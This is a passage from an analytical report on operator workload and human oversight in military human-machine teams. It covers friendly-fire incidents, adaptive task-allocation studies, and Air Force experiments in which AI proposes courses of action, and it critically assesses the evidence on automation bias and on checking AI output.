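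The framework is a concept with no experimental test, and it covers little about workload. A drone that asks the operator a question to reduce its own uncertainty adds a message to the operator's queue, and ten drones may all send questions during the same attack. The framework includes an agent's limitations among the things to estimate, but it has no model of how a person's capacity changes with load. Random choices are also hard on operators, because they can't get used to a schedule that is unpredictable to the enemy.

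Removing the person from the fastest decisions would avoid some of these problems. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes systems that act automatically once a prediction passes a confidence level a person set in advance. But an opponent can learn a fixed level, then stay below it or use decoys to trigger it.

### What happened in combat

The most useful recent case is one in which a US cruiser shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second missed another by one or two plane lengths. The Navy published its inquiry a year later.

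Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the sequence. The strike group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening. The ships and aircraft then lost Link 16, the network through which they share their positions, for about three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Some radio calls went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

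TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An airborne warning aircraft also had radar problems. The people on watch did not know that the system for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty. The inquiry found that the captain had low situation awareness and that the team could not help restore it.

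Queueing models predict that overloaded operators will decide late. The cruiser's crew decided quickly enough, but they were wrong to fire. They had a false picture of the sky and believed the systems producing it were working. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. A model that represents the crew only by their speed and backlog cannot account for errors caused by false beliefs.

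The models fit the next events better. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report that the cruiser was engaging a target, even though a call of "Stop shooting at us" had come over a voice circuit. TWZ reports that the ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. In the four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, failure to notice a problem also caused far more delay than queueing did, although inattention may not fully explain the five minutes on the cruiser.

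The enemy's tempo was only part of the cause. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little challenge from the crew and poor cohesion across the group as causes. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. American equipment failed in much the way an enemy would have wanted, and those failures caused most of the problems with the crew's information.

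In two older cases, crews also made decisions in time, but the decisions were wrong. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported it descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A Patriot killed a US Navy pilot less than two weeks later.

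A single false alarm with a one-minute deadline was enough to get the Patriot crew into trouble, even without a long queue. A task-network model could have shown that the checks would take longer than a minute, but only if the analyst had thought to include a scenario in which a friendly jet looks like a missile.

Evidence from 2026 is much thinner. On the third day of the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter.

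In June, three Iranian pilots said on state television that their raid with two old F-5 jets had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). If that is true, the US lost three F-15s because of two aircraft that never fired at them. But Iran benefits from the claim, and the dates do not fit well. The pilots appear to place their raid on the second day of the war, whereas the F-15s went down at about 7 a.m. local time on the third day.

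On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation is under way, and it is not clear whether anything hit the jet.

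These cases can't show that a high tempo causes friendly fire, because inquiries mostly examine failures. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg fired, and crews under similar pressure must have made many correct decisions that nobody investigated. None of the public accounts includes a measurement of workload, so the cases can't confirm a threshold of 70% utilisation or an IMPRINT score of 60, but they do show that predicting delay is not enough.

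### What a laboratory leaves out

Laboratories can reproduce much of the operator's job. Schraagen (2019) describes early air-defence experiments as highly authentic "staged-world" studies, in which researchers could follow how people reached their decisions. A modern simulator can add displays, radio traffic and a faulty data link.

No ethical experiment can make participants believe they are about to die. The crew of the second jet over the Red Sea watched a missile turn towards them. With a hand on the ejection handle, the pilot decided to give it "one more second", saw the missile's motor burn out, and did not eject. A participant in a simulator can wait one more second at no risk, so the experiment can't show how many people would wait if their lives were in danger.

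Fatigue is easier to produce in an experiment because volunteers can stay awake overnight, but a deployment wears out people and equipment together. When an arresting wire on the Truman failed in May 2025 and the carrier lost another jet, investigators found poor maintenance, too few people and insufficient training, and said the high operational tempo added to the strain. An experiment that varies only sleep would miss these combinations. Training often falls short for similar reasons. Margondai, Willox and Mouloua (2025) write in *Enhancing Decision-Making Under Pressure* that current military methods often fail to prepare people for the stress, uncertainty and time limits of real operations.

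*Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review, found that human factors research has scarcely examined the particular effects of false or manipulated information, and that studies of how well people tell true information from false lack real context and consequences. A sailor who has watched a screen for weeks before the first decoy appears will judge it differently from a participant in an experiment, who expects something to happen within the hour.

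An enemy that learns is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment, because experimenters normally give every participant the same events so that they can compare the results. One remedy is to have a second participant play the attacker and choose when events occur. The attacker would have a fixed number of real and false events to use during a session and would earn money for each of the operator's errors. Other operators would face the same number of events at random times. The difference in errors between the two groups of operators would estimate how much harm comes from the opponent's timing alone, which none of the models can yet predict.

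Even that attacker would have only a few sessions to learn, while a real enemy has months and can study the results of its last attack. Since the Gettysburg incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in its Aegis systems and has changed its training. If those changes make it harder to confuse a crew about which aircraft are friendly, the next opponent has a reason to attack another part of the crew's work, and error rates from the Red Sea will be a poor guide to how well the crew copes.

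## Aids that move work between person and machine

A fixed division of work suits only one level of demand. An operator who supervises eight drones comfortably on patrol may need help during an attack, and may have too little to do if that help continues afterwards. *Adaptive automation* takes over or returns tasks according to the state of the operator or the mission. The software must detect that a change is needed, select which task to move, and determine when to move it back.

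A person could reassign the team's tasks, but Giele, Mioch and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* that this gives a team member extra work just when the team is trying to reduce its workload. They therefore want software to do the reassigning.

### What triggers a change

Designers have tried several kinds of trigger:

- *performance*, such as falling accuracy or slower replies;
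- *bodily signals*, such as heart rate or brain activity;
- *a model of the operator's tasks*, which estimates workload from how long the tasks take, how much thought they need and how often the operator switches between them;
- *mission events*, such as a missile warning.

A performance trigger reacts only after something has gone wrong, and software often cannot score a decision in time. If an operator labels a truck as hostile, it may take an hour to find out whether that was correct. Bodily signals do not depend on scoring decisions, but they have the weaknesses described earlier. Mission events are quick and easy to detect, but they trigger the same help whether the operator is fresh or exhausted. Giele and colleagues favour combining several triggers.

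Some evidence suggests that timing help by bodily signals is worthwhile. *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* (Frame, Boydstun and Lopez, 2019) cites an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which automation switched on and off according to each person's signals. People performed better this way than when the automation followed the same switching pattern but was unconnected to their signals. The benefit therefore came from the timing of the help, not just from having help for part of the session.

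Another possible trigger is inactivity. In *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, Goodman, Miller and colleagues had 36 volunteers play a tablet game in which a new spaceship appeared every two seconds and needed a route to its planet. If the player left a ship alone for two seconds, the software drew a straight line to the planet, ignoring any obstacles. The researchers expected players to draw most of the routes and leave the software only the ones they couldn't get to.

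Players drew the first route for an average of 23 ships per game, down from 126, while the number of routes they redrew doubled from 22 to 44. Scores rose by 39%. Players took 2.6 seconds per ship on average, so they could not have kept up alone, and correcting the software's worst routes was a sensible use of their time. But the software treated inactivity as a sign of overload, and players soon had a good reason to be inactive, so a trigger of this kind can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

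### What moves, and when

The software can take over just part of a task. For example, a robot's operator might stop steering by hand and only mark points on a map for the robot to drive to. Giele and colleagues assign the highest switching cost to giving the operator an entirely new task, a lower one to having the operator take back more of a task already shared with the robot, and the lowest to giving the robot more of that shared task.

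The system weighs the difficulty of reallocating work between the operator and the machine against the operator's workload. An acceptable workload scores 1. When overload begins, the score drops to 0.5, then falls steadily to 0 over five minutes. When the operator has too little work, the score also drops to 0.5, but takes 15 minutes to reach 0. A second score measures how easy a proposed change would be, with 1 for no change. The system averages the two scores for each possible allocation and picks the one with the highest average.

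Suppose an operator is overloaded, and a change that would cure the overload scores 0.3 for ease. Counting only the operator's side, making the change averages (1 + 0.3) ÷ 2, or 0.65, while leaving things alone averages (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.75, when the overload begins. The system therefore waits two minutes, until the workload score has fallen to 0.3. If the operator had too little work instead, it would wait six minutes. It would immediately make a change that scored above 0.5 for ease.

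Giele and colleagues tested the system with one operator and one robot in a search-and-rescue task, and found that workload mostly changed as they intended. A two-minute delay may be reasonable in a search, but the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only about one minute to decide. In air defence, the arrival of a threat would probably be a better trigger than a slow build-up of overload.

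### Switching too often

If the software takes over a task when the operator's heart rate goes above 90 beats a minute and returns it when the rate drops below 90, the task can pass back and forth repeatedly. Losing the task calms the operator, so the software gives it back, and the heart rate rises again. Heart rate also responds slowly, so each switch comes late. Every switch takes effort, and Rowan's experiments suggested that workload may stay raised for up to 30 seconds afterwards.

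Designers can keep a task from switching back and forth too often by leaving a gap between the limits for taking it from the operator and returning it. For instance, the machine could take the task when the operator's heart rate rises to 90 beats per minute and return it when the rate falls to 75. They can also discourage changes that come soon after the last one. Giele and colleagues penalize any new change within 300 seconds, with a penalty that shrinks as time passes.

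Both remedies make the system slower to respond to real changes in demand. If it returns a task to the operator during a lull and a new attack starts a minute later, the penalty may leave the operator with that task. An opponent who alternates attacks and lulls could cause frequent handovers in a system that switches easily, or leave the operator with the wrong tasks in one that does not.

### The Air Force's autonomous manager

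Frame and colleagues developed an *autonomous manager* for the US Air Force, a program that reassigns tasks among the members of a team. They had surveillance analysts in mind, who might have to watch several unrelated video feeds at once. In their basic version, a person and a piece of software share four tasks, and either can do any of them. The manager works as follows:

1. It averages the team's accuracy over the four tasks and compares it with a minimum that the user has set, such as 90%.
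2. If the average is too low, it finds the task with the lowest accuracy and gives it to the other team member.
3. If the average is acceptable, it checks the person's heart rate. If the rate is too high, the software takes over the person's least accurate task. If it is too low, the person gets the software's least accurate task.
4. If the previous allocation worked much better, the manager restores it. This also helps prevent rapid switching.

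In 10,000 simulations by Frame and colleagues, a person doing all four tasks alone averaged 50% accuracy, and the autonomous task manager raised this by about 11 percentage points. The 2019 report gives the managed team's average as 66.33%, which does not match that gain. *Developing an Autonomous Task Manager for Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Human-Machine Teams*, a set of slides by Lopez, Frame and Boydstun (2018), puts the best possible task allocation 5.46 points above the manager's, which implies that the managed team averaged about 61%.

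Much of this gain follows from the set-up. The simulation drew the average accuracy of the person and of the software each at random from between 0 and 100%. The better of two such numbers averages two-thirds, so always choosing the better team member would give about 67% without any skilled management. The manager achieved roughly two-thirds of that possible improvement. When abilities changed abruptly six times per run, the gain fell only to about 10 points.

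These runs show that the manager can learn which teammate is better at which task. They could not test whether relieving a busy person improves performance, because the simulated person's accuracy did not depend on how many tasks the manager had assigned.

In another set of runs, Frame and colleagues made one team member an expert and the other a novice. When the person was the expert, they ended up with nearly all the tasks, and the team did very slightly worse than the person alone. When the software was the expert, the person ended up with almost none. Leaving the person with so few tasks is efficient until the software fails and they have to take over tasks they have not been following.

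### Predicting whether a change will help

The basic manager tries an allocation and observes the result. Fisher, Frame and Stevens, in *Using cognitive agents to design dynamic task allocation systems*, tested managers that predict the effect of a change before making it. Each manager uses a model of how a team member's accuracy depends on workload. After every ten trials, the manager updates the model from the results so far, calculates the expected accuracy of every possible allocation, and chooses the allocation with the highest.

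One of their models assumes that accuracy falls as the number of tasks w increases:

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bw))).

Here a sets the person's general ability, and b, which is negative, sets how much each extra task lowers accuracy. If a is 3 and b is −0.5, accuracy is 73% with four tasks and 82% with three. A second model replaces w, the number of tasks, with (w − 2.5)², so accuracy peaks at a moderate workload. With the same values, accuracy is 87% with four tasks, 95% with three or two, and 87% with one. Taking a task from someone who has four therefore helps under both models, but taking one from someone who has two helps under the first and hurts under the second.

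Fisher and colleagues ran each combination of five managers and five kinds of simulated team member 500 times. Managers did best when their model matched their team members. When it did not, the more complex models could do badly, while a simple one that ignored workload did moderately well throughout. The least encouraging result was that no manager did much better than random task assignment with team members who tired with work and recovered with rest. This is a serious gap, because Savla and Frazzoli's queueing model describes much the same kind of operator. None of the managers modeled fatigue, because the researchers could not reliably estimate the parameters with their software.

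A more detailed model might predict better. *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* (Stevens, Fisher and Frame, 2023) uses ACT-R to simulate a person who looks for a target on a screen, listens for it on the radio, and combines the results to make a decision. The model estimates workload from how active its simulated vision, memory and other faculties are. In the simulation, making the task harder prolonged work on the radio search most, but the sharpest peaks in workload came during the visual search and the decision. Automating the radio search would therefore reduce total workload most, while automating either of the other two tasks would do more to prevent a brief overload.

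Stevens and colleagues compared the model with eight people, who each did an easy and a hard version for 30 minutes. The model reproduced their slower responses in the hard version. It also predicted 22% more workload, but people's average NASA-TLX rating was 59.0 for the hard version and 60.1 for the easy one. Eight people are too few to rule out a real difference, but a manager relying on this model might take tasks away from people who feel no busier than before.

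### IMPACT and the buried details

IMPACT, a control station that the US Air Force Research Laboratory helped develop, lets the operator decide when to hand over work. One person uses it to defend a base with air, ground and sea vehicles. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) explains that the operator calls a *play*, much as a sports coach would. If the operator asks for air surveillance of a building, one program recommends a vehicle based on fuel use and travel time. Another plans a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a third warns the operator if the vehicle will be late.

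An operator who calls plays doesn't have to steer, but still has to keep track of which tasks are finished and who is doing them. IMPACT's Task Manager display was meant to help with this by showing each task as an icon, placed in a row according to its priority. The line around the icon showed whether the task belonged to the operator, a teammate or both. The operator had to open a separate window to see the steps in a task and which were complete.

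Twenty-four people evaluated the display, half working with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. Each teammate had their own vehicles. Participants gave the display average ratings of 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 for its look, icons, priorities and clarity about what to do next. But they did not want to open a window to check progress, and found it hard to see which plays belonged to which task or how the work was divided.

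Frost and colleagues redesigned the display without removing any functions. A bar under each icon now fills as steps are completed, a task and its plays share a colour, and tasks are grouped in columns by who has them. Participants disagreed about whether teammates' tasks should always be visible, but all wanted to be able to see them, so the new version shows those columns on request.

The 2022 paper pools the ratings of the two groups, so it does not show whether people worked better with a human or a machine teammate. The redesign was also still untested. The complaints still matter for adaptive automation, because software that moves a task without making clear who now has it can leave two team members doing it, or neither.

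### Twenty-eight soldiers in ten missions

An aid can also leave the final choice to the team. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, studied such an aid with 28 US Army soldiers in two teams of 14. Each team completed ten simulated combat missions over five days. A team had two squads of seven, each made up of a commander, three drivers and three gunners. Each squad operated one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones.

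In half of the missions, software alerted soldiers when it might help to switch tasks or call a play. The soldiers could then reassign work themselves. For example, a soldier driving a robotic vehicle could stop and act as a lookout for another vehicle.

Mullins and Fiore measured performance by how long the team took to complete the mission, and workload by NASA-TLX without its performance scale. They combined the two into an efficiency score:

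efficiency = standardised performance − standardised workload.

Standardising expresses each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. If a team finishes one standard deviation faster than average and a soldier's workload is half a standard deviation above average, that soldier's efficiency is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A soldier in a mission of average length whose workload is one standard deviation below average scores 0 − (−1), or 1. The score therefore ranks the easier mission above the faster, more demanding one, but a commander trying to reach a position before the enemy might prefer the faster mission.

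The aid raised efficiency by 0.54 standard deviations (p < 0.001), but the first team's average rose only from −0.27 to −0.07, while the second team's rose from −0.70 to 0.00. When the analysis allowed the effect to differ between teams, the remaining general effect was small and no longer statistically significant. The aid may still be useful, but most of the evidence for it comes from the second team.

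Members of the second team knew one another less well, and Mullins and Fiore suggest that the aid made up for this. That is plausible, since people who have worked together for years may not need software to tell them when a colleague could use help. But with only two teams compared, any other difference between them could also explain the result.

The p-value also overstates the strength of the evidence. With 28 soldiers rating ten missions each, there were up to 280 efficiency scores, but they came from only 20 missions, and everyone in a mission had the same completion time. The analysis accounted for repeated ratings from the same soldier but not for these shared times.

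Commanders gained less from the aid than drivers and gunners did, by about 0.47 standard deviations. Everyone on a team had the same mission time, so the difference must come from the workload ratings. Either the aid relieved commanders less than it relieved the others, or it gave them more to do. Mullins and Fiore think commanders had to judge the software's suggestions before passing them on. However, there were only four commanders, and the difference between roles was not statistically significant in the final analysis.

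Soldiers used more words associated with insight, such as "think", and a more positive tone when they had the aid. They may have reasoned together more, as Mullins and Fiore conclude, or the alerts may have given them something to discuss.

The paper reports an efficiency score that combines mission time and workload, but does not report the two separately. The aid may have made missions faster, made them feel easier, or both. Mullins and Fiore conclude that performance gains outweighed increases in workload, but the score alone can't show that workload increased or that missions got faster.

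### Advice for a drone operator

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, reported performance and workload separately. One person supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. The drones flew themselves and flagged possible targets, but the operator had to confirm each target, deal with faults, and choose settings such as altitude and the confidence threshold for alerts.

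The researchers wanted software that could predict the long-term effect of each action, but they had recordings of only a few people doing the task. They made small changes to these recordings and replayed them in the simulator to produce about 1,000 artificial missions. They then trained a machine-learning model on these missions to estimate the value of each action available to the operator. The software displayed up to three of the best actions, which the operator could ignore.

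Operators found 20% more targets with the advice (p = 0.04) and searched 26.2% more of the area (p = 0.002). Both tests were one-sided, checking only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which would also allow for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.08 for the targets, so the evidence is stronger for the increase in area searched.

Average workload was 57.5 with the advice and 58.9 without it, which was not a significant difference. Barr and colleagues interpret this as support for their hypothesis that the advice does not substantially change mental demand. But the study, like the vibrating-vest experiment, could have missed a small increase.

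The advice seems to have helped partly by getting operators to adjust the search more often. They changed the search settings or an area's difficulty rating 6.75 times per mission with the advice, compared with 2.25 times without it. These changes are easy to neglect because no alarm goes off when, for example, a drone is flying too high. In a preliminary version, the advice was in a separate tab from the drones' alerts, and operators who felt pressed to answer the alerts often missed it.

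### When less work is not better

Workload and performance do not always change together, although designers often assume that an aid which lowers workload will improve performance. In the drone search, performance improved while workload hardly changed. For a more detailed test, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, had 41 people work with four simulated drones to find soldiers and label them as friendly, enemy or neutral. Each person did four five-minute missions, with a different division of work in each. The table gives the averages and the number of people who then chose a wrong route for a friendly convoy.

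| Software's part in labelling | Workload | Stress | Correct targets | Wrong routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 10.1 | 84.3% | 4 |
| Suggests a label | 60.8 | 10.6 | 85.0% | 0 |
| Selects a label for the person to confirm | 54.0 | 7.4 | 89.1% | 1 |
| Files a label that the person can change | 52.6 | 8.0 | 88.5% | 2 |

Workload fell and accuracy rose when people went from working without help to confirming the machine's labels, which fits the usual assumption. Suggestions alone saved almost no effort, because people still had to examine the picture and choose a label.

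The last step, in which the software filed the labels itself, does not fit the pattern. Workload was lowest, but people left the largest share of the software's labelling errors uncorrected and found fewer of the targets it had missed than in any other condition, including the one with no help. The researchers did not report a significance test for these differences, and there were too few wrong routes to rank the conditions. Still, these results are what automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough checking, would produce. One participant said, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing."

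An aid is more likely to help if it removes work that contributes little to the operator's judgement. If the machine preselects a label, the operator makes fewer clicks but still has to look at each case. Filing the case automatically saves slightly more effort, but then the operator has no reason to look at it.

Goodman and colleagues used an IMPRINT model to estimate how much performance a team would lose by leaving more work to the person. They varied how long the software waited before drawing a route. With waits of up to 2.6 seconds, simulated players drew the first route for 2% to 20% of ships. With waits of 5.6 to 11.6 seconds, they drew it for 50% to 95%. Longer waits lowered scores and raised workload, but scores at 2.6 and 5.6 seconds did not differ significantly. These results suggest that a team could keep the player involved in about half the routes with little loss in score.

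That result needs testing with real players. The researchers had data for only one waiting time, two seconds, and assumed that reliance on the software would fall linearly as the wait grew. The increase in players' involvement largely follows from that assumption. The acceptable wait also depends on the task, since three extra seconds matter much more when a missile is approaching than when a spaceship is crossing a screen.

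The benefit of keeping people involved is harder to measure than the drawbacks, because it appears only when the software fails. Short experiments probably underestimate it. In the system by Giele and colleagues, the penalty for too little work takes 15 minutes to reach its maximum, but the missions in the spaceship game and the labelling experiment lasted only five minutes. A drone operator's watch may last hours. A better test would vary how much work is left to operators during a long, quiet period, then have the software make a serious mistake.

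## When AI proposes the plan and a person must judge it

In the labelling experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, software made one small judgement at a time for people to check. The US Air Force is now testing software that proposes a whole *course of action*, including which aircraft, weapons and jammers to send against a target and by what route. A person must then choose, repair or reject a plan.

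Most of the people in these tests are air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a radar plane or a control centre. The Air Force calls the tests Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, software companies write tools while battle managers try them and point out problems. Each of the first three sprints covered one of the 52 kinds of decision in an Air Force model of command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

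### The DASH and MASH experiments

In April 2025, four companies and an Air Force team wrote software to work out which actions, from attack to resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable for a given object on the map. US and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario unaided, then similar ones with the tools. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported for the Air Force that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid answers as people alone, with a similar error rate. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the unaided run came first.

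The second sprint, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. People took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, according to Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which reports his figures, calculates that the software was 400 times as fast per option. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times as fast. The two officers were probably measuring different things.

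They also described the quality of the options differently. Ohlund said the software's error rates were about the same as people's, and that one company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to over 90% with a single fix. Claude stressed that some of the options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of software that proposes a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. To catch that mistake, a battle manager has to know how the weapon finds its target and check that against the weather.

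The third sprint, in September 2025, set harder planning problems. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, linked the three kinds of decision. One tool worked out what could be done about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the support each option needed. Six companies and an Air Force team wrote the software, and members of the Space Force worked as operators alongside Air Force battle managers. The operators also evaluated the tools while the developers sat directly behind them, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

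The most concrete result from MASH comes from one captain, Adam Sochia. His team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and a week later it completed five or six in that time with the tool. That is about ten minutes per tasking, so people were presumably still doing a good deal of work on each. During that week the team had also gained practice, and the developers had improved the software. Ohlund gave only "initial trends" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, because the data analysis was still under way.

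### What 97% against 48% shows

In the third DASH, crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom faced problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

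The speed advantage is hard to doubt, but the percentages are harder to interpret. The published accounts leave out who judged the plans, whether the judges knew which ones came from software, and how many plans there were. Officers can reasonably disagree about whether a risky plan is viable, and a judge who had spent two weeks helping to improve a tool might be lenient towards its plans. Without the number of plans, 97% could mean 32 out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000.

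The comparison is also between the best machine and the typical person. If seven equally good tools each had an 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and judges assessed 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93% through luck alone. Such luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points unless the judges saw very few plans, so the best tool probably did outperform the typical participant. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

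In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund described several other disadvantages the human planners faced. The organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for sea, space and cyber operations, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The planners worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents. The software received the same documents, but the company behind the 97% had first reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use.

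These conditions make the experiment a poor measure of how well experienced staff plan familiar missions. It may be a better guide to planning in the first days of a war, when an enemy will try to create problems that nobody has practised.

The experiment did not fully test how the software handled weather. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the sprint, told SIGNAL Media that weather data had been a key focus, but DVIDS reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced effects such as a closed airfield. Crews therefore had to deal with weather, although the 97% figure may not reflect how well the software would use real weather data. This gap is significant because Claude's example of a bad plan from the previous sprint involved a weapon unsuited to cloud.

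The time comparison leaves out the work that remained after the software finished. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If checking and repairing a plan takes five minutes, the total is about six minutes, still only about a third of the original 19. Generating courses of action is also just one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If the other 12 take an hour altogether, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one shortens the whole process by 23%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

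Published results on workload are even more limited. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data in the second sprint, but Henley gives no figures in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. A photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows researchers analysing workload data on 22 July 2026, during the latest sprint. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, who led that sprint for the Air Force Research Laboratory, as saying it had demonstrated that a well-designed team can "free up an operator's cognitive resources".

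None of these accounts gives a NASA-TLX score, a heart rate or a count of missed messages. Frost may well be right, but faster planning does not guarantee a lighter workload, because a crew that completes five times as many taskings in an hour could be just as busy as before.

### From making plans to checking them

In the second sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour for about 20 problems. One person spending ten seconds on each option would need nearly 17 hours to review 6,000. Ten seconds is enough to read a short description, but hardly enough to check range, fuel, weather and the position of friendly forces.

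The operator in this example has three minutes to choose from about 300 options for each problem. Staying below 70% utilisation leaves about two minutes of work per problem, enough to look at 12 options for ten seconds each or four for 30 seconds each. The operator never sees the other 288 or more. The software ranked the options according to the commander's intent and the changing situation, so in practice its ranking largely determines the choice.

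A large set of options can still be useful. Ohlund argues that exploring many plans and carrying out only a few keeps options open as the situation develops. If the enemy shoots down a tanker aircraft, for example, the software can look for a plan that doesn't need it, and nobody has to have read all the other plans.

The options at the top of the list may share a mistake. If 70% of the options are valid and the errors are independent, the chance that the top three are all invalid is only 2.7%. But software that ignores cloud makes the same mistake with every infrared weapon, and if it ranks those weapons highest, all 12 options that the operator sees may fail. The operator may even take their similarity as a sign that they are valid. Three plans that use different kinds of weapon would probably give the operator a better choice than 12 variations on one plan.

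Linking tools makes mistakes more likely and harder to find. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. If the first tool misidentifies a ship, the others may plan a sound attack on the wrong one, and a reviewer who checks only the route and the weapons will miss the mistake.

People outside the military have also had too little time to check AI output. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes research teams that worked with AI to a deadline. Participants complained that they had no time to absorb the output and make informed decisions about it, and some admitted that they sacrificed quality to keep going. About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment, the one stage where it could not have undone a mistake. The evidence is comments from a few teams, but using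 less AI output where errors would do the most harm is a sensible response when there is too little time to check it.

### Too much trust and too little

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. An operator who does this still has to read the advice and then does all the planning as well. The War Zone describes a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who feared that an AI assistant would be dangerous and switched it off before it could help.

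Evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. One possible explanation is that people in a hurry do whatever is quickest. They will tend to approve a plan if approval takes one click and writing a better plan takes ten minutes, but ignore advice if reading it takes longer than deciding alone.

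Military staff may be especially prone to automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, gives some reasons to expect this. The need for fast decisions could lead officers to delegate to software they know makes mistakes, and many officers lack the technical training to recognise its risks.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested good and bad advice in an F-16 simulator. Half of the 28 participants had military pilot experience and half had little or no flying experience. Each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, using four CCAs to find and destroy enemy air defences. In each mission, they had to decide whether each of five radar sources was a real target or a decoy.

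A tablet in the cockpit combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each source. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could open the readings from individual drones to check the score. The experimenters made the scores accurate in some cases and misleading in others.

When the advice was mostly bad, participants followed it less often, but it still misled them, and they identified fewer sources correctly. Both effects were large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.58 for following the advice and 0.54 for accuracy. Average trust, which participants entered on the tablet as they flew, was 3.8 out of 5 in missions with mostly good advice and 2.4 in those with mostly bad advice.

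After they attacked a source or dismissed it as a decoy, they also received a message showing whether they had been right. Operators in combat often lack this help, and a commander who rejects a plan may never learn whether it would have worked.

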